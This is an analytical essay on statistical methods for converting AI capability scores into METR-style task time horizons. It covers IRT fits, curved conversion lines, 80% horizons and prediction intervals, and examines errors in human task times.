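The argument assumes that ability rises linearly with the date and that horizons grow exponentially with it. Together, these trends make the logarithm of the horizon a linear function of ability. But any two quantities that rise linearly over time are linear functions of each other, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Ability would have the same relationship with the logarithm of computer memory sold per year if those sales grew exponentially over the same period. Because the argument assumes exponential growth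 in horizons, which is METR's finding, it can't also be used to confirm that finding.

The fit across tasks would be just as valid if ability had grown unevenly over time, because IRT doesn't use release dates and the human times come from people who did the tasks without reference to any AI model. METR's tasks that are harder for AI also tend to take people longer, and the R² of 0.81 measures how closely difficulty and human time are related.

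*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a reason for the shape that doesn't involve dates either. In the Bradley–Terry model of competitions, each player has a strength, and the chance of winning is the player's own strength divided by the sum of both. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* notes that computer players of the board game Hex behave much like this, because a player with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two-thirds of the time. If a task is the opponent and its strength is its duration t, a model with a horizon h succeeds with probability

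P = h / (h + t)

which is the same as σ(ln h − ln t). A model with a two-hour horizon then succeeds at two-thirds of one-hour tasks. In this picture the difficulty of a task is simply the logarithm of its duration, so the line has to be straight. Measured durations are noisy, and the post allows for that with an extra parameter. Its picture is a hypothesis about tasks, and data on tasks can contradict it, as Nguyen and Fithian's nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes does to some extent.

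BRIDGE's doubling time of six months is only partly independent evidence for METR's trend, because BRIDGE is calibrated on METR's tasks. The human times and the results of the 14 older models both come from METR. But BRIDGE's estimate of the growth in ability since Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes entirely from other benchmarks, so its agreement with METR's trend over that period adds some independent evidence.

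### Horizons at 80% success

At 50% success a task's discrimination makes no difference, because θ − b is zero. For any other success rate it matters. The IRT formula can be written as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

and at 80% success the left side is again ln 4, or 1.386. Solving for the difficulty gives

b = θ − ln 4 / a

The 80% horizon is the human time that the conversion line gives for the difficulty at which the model has an 80% chance of success. With a discrimination of 1, that difficulty is 1.386 units below the model's ability. Human time grows by a factor of 2.26 per unit of difficulty, and 2.26 to the power 1.386 is about 3.1, so the 80% horizon is 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours therefore has an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes. With a discrimination of 2, its 80% horizon would be 68 minutes, and with 0.5 it would be 12 or 13 minutes.

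Choosing a is difficult because every task has its own value, and the average doesn't work well. Suppose half the tasks have a discrimination of 0.5 and half 3.5, so the average is 2. With a = 2, the formula makes the 50% horizon 1.8 times the 80% horizon. If we instead average the success rates of the two kinds of task and find where that average reaches 80%, the ratio is 2.3, because the tasks with low discrimination pull the average success rate down over a wide range.

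In their appendix, Liu and colleagues avoid the choice by calculating a model's chance of success on every task, averaging it over groups of 15 tasks with similar estimated times, and finding the time at which the average falls to 80%. For the best models, that time is about 40 minutes, a third of the 50% horizon. The formula would have given about 70 minutes with the average discrimination across all tasks, 2.17.

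METR's measured 80% horizons are much further from the 50% ones. Kwa and colleagues found them four to six times shorter, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly eleven (4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Some of the difference is noise in one model's results, but BRIDGE would give a smaller ratio even with perfect data. It plots success against an estimated time for each task, which is only the task's difficulty expressed in minutes. Some tasks that take people half an hour are unexpectedly hard for AI, and these keep the success rate METR measures below 80% except on very short tasks. BRIDGE assigns those tasks a longer estimated time, so they no longer count as half-hour tasks. To predict a horizon that METR would measure, one has to account for this variation in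 difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian do by averaging over the difficulties at each human time.

The same appendix reports that o3 had a shorter 80% horizon than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and suggests that extended reasoning may help more at marginal success rates than at high ones. The fit can't support this, because in the two-parameter formula a model with higher ability has a better chance on every task. Two models compared on the same tasks therefore rank in the same order at 50% and 80%. A different order could only come from comparing them on different tasks, or from the smoothing.

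### Predicting human times on other benchmarks

A line fitted to METR's tasks is more useful if it also gives the right times for tasks from other sources. Liu and colleagues could check this on SWE-bench Verified, where software engineers had sorted issues into four groups by estimated completion time, and on Cybench, where the first human solvers' times are on record.

The BRIDGE paper compares its method with two simpler ones. The first measures a task's difficulty by the share of models that solved it, without adjusting for which models tried it. This goes wrong when strong models attempt one benchmark and weak models another. If half of a group that includes GPT-2 solves one task, and half of a group of 2025 models solves another, the second task is much harder, but this method rates them as equally difficult. The second method asks a language model (GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro) to read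 the task and guess how long a person would need.

On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's estimates rise from each time group to the next, and it did better than all the alternatives. It put 41.6% of the 500 tasks in the right group, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5.2. But 261 of the tasks are in the group from 15 minutes to an hour, so putting every task there would be right 52% of the time. BRIDGE was right on 77% of the tasks in the group under 15 minutes and only 18% of those in the next one, mostly because its estimates, which cluster between 4 and 15 minutes, were too short. Overall, BRIDGE sorts the tasks somewhat better than chance, with a weighted kappa of 0.23 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but it doesn't get the minutes right.

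The results on Cybench look better:

| Method | Estimates between half and double the real time | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BRIDGE | 12 of 13 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro's guesses | 5 of 13 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.2's guesses | 1 of 13 | −0.60 |
| Share of models that solved the task | 2 of 13 | −1.37 |

BRIDGE's predictions are within a factor of two for 12 of the 13 tasks, which is the 92.3% that the paper reports. The R² of 0.45 is much less impressive. It means that BRIDGE's typical error is about three-quarters of the error from predicting the average time for every task. Both results are possible because the 13 times don't differ very much, so the average is also within a factor of two for many tasks.

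The 13 tasks are also the ones that at least one model solved. Cybench's challenges range from under five minutes to more than a day, and the hard ones that no model solved are missing from the comparison. Excluding them is sensible because IRT can't place them, but it leaves BRIDGE untested on tasks that current models can't solve, whose times forecasters most want to know. A first-solve time also differs from METR's human time because it is the fastest team's time in a competition, whereas METR averages the times of several people who succeeded.

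Medals and valid entries on MLE-bench give a weaker check. BRIDGE estimates that most medals would take a person between 4 and 64 hours and that valid entries would take much less. Any method based on pass rates would put them in that order, because winning a medal requires a valid entry. Only the hour estimates are informative, and Liu and colleagues have no human times to compare them with.

The comparison is slightly biased against language models' guesses, because the prompt for SWE-bench Verified told the models to lean towards higher estimates when unsure, on the grounds that engineers usually underestimate. GPT-5.2's guesses turned out too high. Still, guessed times can have a large effect on horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which is based on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, uses times estimated by a language model and gives Gemini 3 Pro a horizon of 22.3 hours,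 while METR measured under four. Part of the gap arises because the WeirdML estimates are for a median AI researcher working without AI help, whereas METR let people use language models on some of its research tasks, which shortens the human times.

### Anchoring on tasks or on models

Apart from METR's horizons, the data for the model-level line are easy to get. Ho and colleagues used published averages, and their fit runs in seconds. Liu and colleagues had to collect results task by task and ran many of the models themselves, allowing up to 1,000 steps per attempt on three of the benchmarks. They cut MLE-bench from 75 competitions to 38 to save computing power.

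BRIDGE has 170 calibration points and the model-level line has about 26, but BRIDGE's advantage is smaller than these counts suggest. Each of the 26 abilities comes from at least four benchmark averages, while each of the 170 difficulties comes from at most 14 pass/fail results. The tasks also come in families of similar problems, and a model that solves one problem in a family tends to solve the others. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families among the 228 tasks of TH1.1. For 29% of the 228 tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate because METR had no usable human attempts. Errors in these estimates affect both methods, but a model's horizon depends on many tasks, which averages out some of the errors.

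BRIDGE estimates a human time for each task, which a line fitted across models can't do. But that line is fitted to METR's horizons, so its predictions are on METR's scale and reflect the scatter in METR's estimates. Predicting 80% horizons this way requires only a second fit, with no assumptions about discrimination.

Among the strongest models of late 2025, the ECI ranked Gemini 3 Pro first at the time, whereas BRIDGE put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead. (The ECI ranking is from the live index. The founding paper's data end on 17 November 2025, as Ho notes, a day before Gemini 3 Pro came out.) Liu and colleagues think the rankings probably differ because the methods draw on different benchmarks, and their table of results supports this. Claude Opus 4.5 has results only on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude models tend to do better than their overall ability suggests, while Gemini 3 Pro has results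 on four benchmarks, including the professional work in GDPval.

METR's later measurements supported BRIDGE's ranking of the models, but neither BRIDGE's nor Epoch's time estimates. Epoch's conversion gave Gemini 3 Pro 4.9 hours and Claude Opus 4.5 2.6 hours, as Aigazine reported. METR measured 3 hours 44 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, and 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although on the older task suite. Epoch's estimate was therefore about 30% too high for Gemini 3 Pro and 46% too low for Claude Opus 4.5. BRIDGE's estimate of two hours for the best model was less than half of METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, and only just inside METR's wide interval, which starts at 1 hour 49 minutes. Some of that shortfall is to be expected, because a line that predicts time from difficulty pulls the horizons of strong models towards the average task.

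## Checking whether the line should be straight

A straight conversion line, whether fitted to AI models or to tasks, assumes that each equal step in ability multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If one step takes an AI model from 10 minutes to 20 minutes, the same step should take a stronger model from 10 hours to 20 hours.

The line would not be straight if difficulty for AI rose unevenly with human time. For example, if half-hour tasks were mostly ten-minute tasks with more typing, an AI model that could do the short ones could usually do the long ones. A small gain in ability would then raise its horizon from ten minutes to half an hour. The same gain might add much less between an hour and a day, where tasks require more planning. The line can also bend if the benchmarks behind the ability score exaggerate or understate the gaps between some AI models.

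A high R² doesn't rule out a curved relation, because a straight line can still fit one well. The test is to fit a second curve that is free to bend and compare it with the line on data that neither was fitted to. On the data used for fitting, the flexible curve will always fit at least as well as the line.

### Letting the line bend

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, ran this test in October 2026 on METR's TH1.1 results for 26 AI models. They compared four fits, which all build on the formula

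ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(θ − f(log t))

Here f converts a task's human time t into difficulty.

- In METR's original fit, f(log t) is simply log t, and each AI model has its own slope β.
- The shared-slope fit is the same, but with a single β for all AI models. Nguyen and Fithian use it as their baseline.
- In the shared-spline fit, f is a smooth curve, made of cubic pieces, that can bend but never fall. All AI models share it.
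- The IRT fit adds variation between tasks. A task's difficulty is f(log t) plus one random offset for its family and another of its own.

The baseline came from METR (2026), which compared ways of fitting its data by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. The more strongly the fit pulled each AI model's slope towards the average, the better the predictions were, and they were best when all the slopes were equal. Fitting a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

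METR had also considered splines. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) explains that a curve with two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately, so an AI model that improves on tasks it rarely solves can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. METR kept the simple curve partly because it had too few tasks to support more parameters, and partly because its calculations already took about 300,000 fits. When it tried splines, it fitted a separate one to each AI model, and these didn't beat the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think the separate splines were the problem, because the shape of a shared curve can be estimated from all 26 AI models at once.

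The IRT fit also accounts for the similarity of repeated runs on the same task. These runs all succeed or all fail 83% of the time, while the baseline implies about 60%. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than eight runs on different tasks, and the IRT fit gives them less weight.

### Comparing the fits on unseen tasks

These fits forecast a probability of success, such as 70%, but each run either succeeds or fails. Statisticians grade such forecasts with proper scoring rules, which are penalties that are lowest, on average, when the forecast equals the true probability. The Brier score, one such rule, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. If an AI model solves a task 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 after a success and 0.49 after a failure, which averages 0.21. Forecasts of 90% and 50% would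 each average 0.25.

Nguyen and Fithian used the Brier score, the log score, and two scores that evaluate the 50% and 80% horizons directly. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes severely. The penalty for a failure is 2.3 after a forecast of 90% and 6.9 after a forecast of 99.9%. For the 80% horizon, a failure on a shorter task adds 0.8 to the score and a success on a longer task adds 0.2. Setting the horizon too long adds penalties for failures, and setting it too short adds penalties for successes, so the total is lowest at the task length where the AI model succeeds 80% of the time.

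The 79 task families were split into five groups. Each group was held out in turn, and models fitted on the other four were scored on their predictions for it. Each family stayed within one group so that near-copies of a held-out task weren't used in fitting. Combining the four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks and families gave 12 comparisons. The shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of the 12, and both fits that let the line bend beat the shared slope on all 12.

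The bent fit improves modestly on the straight one. For most individual AI models, the interval around the improvement includes zero, so the evidence for a bend comes from pooling the models. Much of the improvement is for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the two fits are nearly the same.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

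Nguyen and Fithian's fitted curve is close to a straight line except for one flat stretch, where tasks that take people 3 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

They suggest two plots for spotting such stretches. One shows each task's difficulty against its human time, with the fitted curve drawn through the points. Where the curve is flat and the points are widely scattered, either difficulty is hard to predict in that range or human time is the wrong predictor. The other shows each AI model's chance of success on tasks of several fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Where the curves for two lengths run close together, as they do for 4 and 15 minutes, human time does little to predict which tasks an AI model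 can do.

Across the whole range, human time still predicts difficulty well. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, suspected that METR's straight line held only for tasks under a minute. A commenter checked by refitting the average success rate without METR's set of very short tasks. Each doubling of human time lowered success by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 7.2 in the original fit, but R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51, which leaves a lot of scatter around the line. Some of the scatter comes from errors in the human times, which Nguyen and Fithian take as given. These errors widen the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, according to ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*.

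Made-up numbers show how a flat stretch affects a straight conversion line. Suppose each unit of ability doubles the horizon, except for one unit that raises it from 2 to 32 minutes, which is four doublings. The table compares these horizons with a least-squares line fitted to the logarithms of the first six.

| Ability | Horizon | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 30 seconds | 22 seconds |
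| −1 | 1 minute | 1.3 minutes |
| 0 | 2 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| 1 | 32 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 64 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 3 | 128 minutes | 172 minutes |
| 4 (not used in the fit) | 4.3 hours | 9.8 hours |
| 5 (not used in the fit) | 8.5 hours | 33 hours |

Despite its R² of 0.95, the line is too steep above the flat stretch. It rises by 1.77 doublings per unit of ability, but the horizon there doubles only once per unit. At ability 5, the line predicts a horizon four times too long.

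The curve also may not stay straight above the range that METR has tested. Nguyen and Fithian point out that longer tasks could bring another flat stretch or a steep one, but a straight fit can't reveal either.

### Why METR's horizons hide the bend

Fitting a straight line from ability scores to METR's published horizons avoids most of this problem, because METR's own fit assumes there is no bend. Nguyen and Fithian linearly rescaled the abilities from their IRT fit and compared them with the logarithms of METR's horizons, which gave an R² of 0.996. These abilities matched METR's horizons more closely than the horizons they calculated from their own bent curve. METR's fit uses results on tasks of every length to estimate each horizon, so the flat stretch has little influence on it. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR may be measuring ability and reporting it as time.

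shash42 found something similar by a cruder method, calculating horizons from each AI model's overall accuracy, the list of task lengths and a fixed slope of 0.7. Even without knowing which tasks each AI model had solved, this reproduced METR's exponential trend.

The assumed shape can also produce odd results for a single AI model. METR edited the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although the edited results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at longer task lengths, where METR has few tasks to constrain the fit. Across the other reasonable curves that METR tried, the 50% horizon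 of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* notes that there is no strong theoretical reason to use a logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the logistic curve with exponential decay on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. An AI model with a one-hour horizon has a 6% chance of completing a four-hour task under exponential decay and a 20% chance under a logistic curve with a slope of 1. The two curves still ranked the AI models similarly and gave similar horizons.

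So the right shape depends on what the user wants to predict. A straight line is a sensible choice for predicting the figure METR would publish with its usual fit. Nguyen and Fithian's curve is better for finding the length of task that an AI model really completes half the time, and the difference matters most for horizons between 2 and 30 minutes.

### Four trajectories through the same data

A shape that fits every measured AI model may still not hold for the next one. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) demonstrated this for the growth of ability over time. Moss fitted a Bayesian IRT model to METR's TH1.1 data. In the model, each task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount specific to that task. Ability follows one of four trajectories over release dates: a straight line, an accelerating quadratic, a power law that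 can speed up or slow down, or an S-curve that levels off.

All four fit past data about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by about six points at most, and their Brier scores were nearly identical. But their forecasts were very different, as the average dates for reaching two 50% horizons show.

| Trajectory | One month | 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
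| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The S-curve almost never reaches either of its flat ends. In a reply to Moss, Korenblit also tried a line with a break, which fell in early 2024. It fitted only slightly better than an unbroken line.

A straight line and a gentle curve for converting ability to time horizon can give nearly the same horizons for every measured AI model but very different ones for a model with much higher ability. Moss's trajectories, which relate ability to calendar time, have the same weakness.

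Moss's 80% horizons were also very different from METR's. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported about 15 minutes. Moss got 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random from tasks of that length.

The gap arises because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Take an AI model with a one-hour horizon and the success formula P = h/(h + t). It has an 80% chance at a typical 15-minute task. Suppose that half the tasks of each length are as hard as typical tasks eight times as long, and half are as easy as typical tasks one-eighth as long. The model's chances at 15-minute tasks become 33% and 97%, which average 65%. The average reaches 80% only at tasks of about 5 minutes. At one hour, the chances are 11% and 89%, which average 50%, so the 50% horizon doesn't change.

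METR's Thomas Kwa replied that METR's horizons are closer to random-task horizons, because its fit includes every task of each length, hard or easy. Moss agreed that it had been a mistake to call them typical-task horizons, but doubted that they were random-task horizons either. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI models. Barry suspected that Moss's figures were low because many human times are rough estimates, and Moss's fit treats the errors in them as real variation in difficulty. Because the experts disagree this much, a report that gives an 80% conversion line should state which method produced the horizons used to fit it.

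### Whether the units need a meaning

Nguyen and Fithian cite a more basic objection, that equal steps on either scale have no meaning of their own. The spacing of ability scores depends on which S-curve the statistician chose. On the logistic curve, going from 50% to 88% on a benchmark takes about the same increase in ability as going from 88% to 98%. On the Cauchy curve, another S-shape that METR tried on its own data, the second gain takes more than five times as large an increase. If we assume only that better AI models score higher, we can rank the models but can't measure how far apart they are.

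Hours are a fixed unit, but equal gains in hours may not be equal gains in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just under five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve. Measured in hours, that one update was a bigger advance than all previous progress in computing. Taking logarithms avoids this absurd result, but it treats every doubling of the horizon as an equal gain. The time people need may also grow exponentially with task difficulty, in which case exponential growth in horizons would partly reflect how people work.

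A conversion can work even if the score's units have no meaning, though. Suppose Ho and colleagues had published the square of each ability score, S = C². The formula exp(3.69C − 4.58) would become exp(3.69√S − 4.58), and a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against S would be a curve. GPT-5's predicted horizon would still be 181 minutes. The conversion does depend on AI models with the same score continuing to have similar horizons as new models arrive and Epoch adds benchmarks.

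The objection matters more for AI models that score above the calibration set. For a model that scores between two measured models, their horizons limit the conversion error, however the scores are spaced. Above the strongest measured model, the prediction depends on the next five points having the same effect on the horizon as the last five, and neither scale guarantees that.

### Testing a particular line

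The simplest check is to plot the residuals (the logarithm of each measured horizon minus the line's prediction) against ability. If a straight line is the right shape, the residuals should scatter around zero along its whole length. A run of residuals with the same sign suggests a bend.

The seven AI models with TH1.0 horizons that Ho and colleagues scored show such a pattern. Their measured horizons differ from the straight line fitted through them as follows:

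| Model | Ability score C | Measured horizon relative to the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 13% below |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 14% below |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 25% above |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 69% above |
| o3 | 2.51 | 17% below |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 4% below |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 22% below |

The horizons fall below the line at both ends and above it in the middle, as they would if the true curve flattened towards the top. But the two in the middle both belong to Claude models, which tend to do better on software than their overall scores suggest, and this could produce the same pattern. Labelling each point with its developer makes such effects easy to spot. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is unlikely to explain the pattern, because METR's fit largely smooths it away.

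The next step is to fit a curve as well as a line, for example by adding a C² term. This raises R² for the seven models from 0.95 to 0.98, but adding a term never lowers R², so the increase alone doesn't show that the relationship is curved.

The next step is to fit the line and the curve to the five older AI models and compare their predictions for the newest ones. The line predicts 135 minutes for Grok 4 and 220 for GPT-5, and the curve predicts 103 and 114. METR measured 109 and 138, so the curve is closer for both.

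The curve would still be a bad choice for stronger models. Fitted to all seven points, it peaks at a score of about 2.87 and then turns down, so it would give better AI models shorter horizons. At a score of 3.0 it predicts 2.3 hours, while the line predicts 9. A curve that can't fall, like Nguyen and Fithian's spline, avoids this problem, but seven points are too few to show how quickly it should flatten. The full calibration set of a couple of dozen AI models allows a better test, in which several models from more than one developer are held back. If the line and the curve predict those models about equally well, the line is the simpler choice, and it's worth reporting the curve's prediction next to it.

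## Putting error bars on a converted horizon

Even if the line has the right shape, the converted horizon can be far off. The ability score, METR's horizons for the calibration models, and the human times behind those horizons may each be wrong. The line is also uncertain because it is fitted to a couple of dozen models at most. Some of these errors vary from model to model and appear as scatter around the line. Others shift every model in the same direction and are easy to overlook because they don't show up in the fit.

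### The ability score

Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from about 2.5 points below its ECI score to 4.4 points above it. Because the converted horizon doubles with every 5 points, that uncertainty alone widens Epoch's 4.9-hour estimate to a range of 3.5 to 9 hours.

The error bars in the founding paper don't support this kind of calculation. Ho and colleagues shifted one model's ability and recorded how big a shift raised the total error of the fit by 5%. A long bar means the benchmarks only loosely determine the score, but because the 5% threshold is a convention, the bar has no stated chance of containing the true value.

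Scores based on few benchmarks are the least reliable. A model needs only four results to enter the founding paper's fit, and its developer often chooses which results to publish. Suppose an index averages the abilities implied by each benchmark, and a model's five benchmarks imply 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7, for a score of 2.50. If the developer leaves out the worst result, the score rises to 2.55 and the converted horizon gets 20% longer. The fitted line corrects for this if every developer does it to the same degree, since the calibration models' scores are inflated too, but not if one developer is more selective than the others.

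The choice of benchmarks also matters. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its weight in the fit, even though this adds no data. They also think their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which favours models that are strong in those areas over models that are strong at software.

### The measured horizons

METR publishes a 95% interval with each horizon, and the intervals have widened as models have improved.

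| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (TH1.0) | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (TH1.0) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (TH1.1) | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12 |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR was similarly cautious about the top of the range for Opus 4.5, and said it would be surprised if the model's horizon were really above 20 hours.

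These intervals come from a bootstrap. METR redraws the task families at random with replacement, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task. It refits the success curve to each redrawn dataset and reports the spread of the results. The interval therefore shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. METR considers this the largest source of error, often a factor of two in each direction.

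A few tasks can change a model's horizon substantially. About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. When METR dropped the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7, while most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Four RE-Bench tasks caused almost all of the drop. Opus 4.5 had solved them 0% to 50% of the time, compared with 86% to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR's explanation is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems like these.

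Much of this error does not show up in the scatter around a conversion line. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-5's interval corresponds to a typical error of a factor of about 1.4. The seven models in the earlier table miss their own line by a typical factor of 1.35, slightly less than GPT-5's measurement error alone. They lie so close to the line because they all attempted the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain tasks that suit AI, every horizon rises together and the line rises with them. The scatter is therefore a fair guide to how far METR's next published figure may fall from the line, but not to how far that figure may fall from the horizon on software work in general.

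### The human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact when it fits a model's success curve. To measure the error in these times, METR compared repeated attempts at the same task, and compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts at about four per task, and averaging four successful attempts narrows the 80% range to a factor of about 1.65.

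People have timed few of the longest tasks, so their lengths are mostly expert guesses, which are likely to be too high. If an expert's guesses for many tasks err at random, the tasks with the longest estimates will tend to be ones the expert overestimated. This makes strong models' 50% horizons too long.

METR tried to measure the effect by adding more noise to the times, recording how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggests that the 50% horizons of the strongest models are about 30% too long, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, counting every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours, lowers recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

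Failed human attempts create an error in the other direction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that people succeeded in 61% of their attempts at tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies 157 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1. Only 110 of HCAST's 189 tasks had even one success. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times only. If two people finish a task in one and four hours and a third gives up after six, the estimate is still two hours. The third person would have needed more than six hours, so the mean for all three is above 2.88 hours.

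METR left out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, and it acknowledges that counting them would make the estimated task lengths longer.

ErnestScribbler carried these uncertainties through to the horizons in November 2026. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertain human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, since errors in individual tasks partly cancel. But if the people METR timed were all faster or all slower than typical professionals by as much as one person usually differs from another, the errors wouldn't cancel, and every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

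For a strong model, METR's noise correction and the correction for failed attempts nearly offset each other. Lowering a horizon by 30% and then raising it by 28% to 47% leaves it between 10% shorter and 3% longer. Applying only one correction could therefore make a horizon less accurate, but the two analyses make different assumptions, so the near-offset isn't a reason to ignore both.

If every human time is off by the same factor, the conversion line moves up or down but its slope doesn't change, so points per doubling and doubling times stay the same. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. The slope could be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. The long tasks would then look too short, and horizons would be underestimated more for strong models than for weak ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

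### Working out a prediction interval

Scores and horizons that differ from model to model in their errors leave the points scattered around the line, and the scatter sets the range in which a new model's measured horizon should fall. The standard formula for this prediction interval, on the logarithmic scale, is

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (C₀ − C̄)² / Σ(C − C̄)²)

Here ŷ is the line's prediction for a new model with score C₀, n is the number of calibration models, and C̄ is their average score. The typical miss s is √(sum of squared residuals / (n − 2)). The multiplier t comes from a t-distribution table and depends on n − 2 and the coverage wanted.

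Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's scatter around the line, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows with distance from the average score. Leaving out the 1 gives the confidence interval of the line, which is narrower because it covers only uncertainty about the line.

For the seven models with TH1.0 horizons, the line is

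ln(horizon in minutes) = 3.19C − 3.29

The average score is 2.217, the sum of squared deviations from it is 0.942, and s is 0.304. With seven models, n − 2 is 5, so t is 2.57 for a 95% interval. The table shows the formula applied to GPT-4.5, whose score is inside the calibration range, and to a hypothetical model whose score is beyond it.

| | GPT-4.5 | Hypothetical stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
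| Ability score | 2.09 | 3.0 |
| Predicted horizon | 30 minutes | 9 hours |
| Value of the square root | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Factor in each direction | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 95% prediction interval | 13 to 69 minutes | 3.2 to 26 hours |

The confidence interval of the line at a score of 3.0 is only 4.5 to 18 hours, so a new model's horizon will fall outside it too often for it to serve as a prediction range.

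With 26 calibration models and the same scatter, the factor for a model near the average score would shrink from 2.3 to 1.9. Adding more calibration models can't bring it below about 1.8, because the new model still has its own scatter.

The usual errors in scores and horizons are already part of the scatter, so they don't need to be added to this interval. But the formula assumes that the scatter is the same everywhere, and METR measures strong models much less precisely than weak ones, so the range of 3.2 to 26 hours is probably too narrow. The range also assumes that the straight line is correct.

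### Noise in the score flattens the slope

Errors in the horizons move the points on the plot up or down at random, which makes the slope less certain without tilting it in a particular direction. Errors in the scores move the points sideways. A model with lucky benchmark results ends up too far right, and an unlucky one too far left. The cloud of points becomes wider but no taller, so the fitted line comes out flatter than the true one. In a large sample,

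fitted slope ≈ true slope × (1 − variance of the score errors / variance of the scores)

The seven scores have a variance of 0.157. If a typical score error were 0.1 units, or 2.4 ECI points, the variance of the errors would be 0.01, about 6% of the total. The true slope would then be 3.41 instead of 3.19. For a model with a score of 3.0, the steeper line would give a 19% longer horizon.

Whether to correct for this depends on the use. The flatter line is right for a new model similar to the calibration models, because a high score is partly luck and the flatter line allows for that. A much stronger model from a later generation scores higher mainly because it is more capable, so the flatter line will tend to put its horizon too low. The flatter line will also tend to give too long a doubling time when it is used to convert a growth rate in scores.

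### What a high R² proves

The seven models' R² of 0.95 is weaker evidence that the score predicts the horizon than it looks, because newer models tend to have both higher scores and longer horizons, and any two quantities that rise over the years will be correlated. Release date alone predicts the horizon almost as well as the score does. A straight line from month of release to the logarithm of the horizon has an R² of 0.92. Counted from March 2023, the release months are 0 for GPT-4, 14 for GPT-4o, 23 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25 for o3, 26 for Claude Opus 4, 28 for Grok 4 and 29 for GPT-5.

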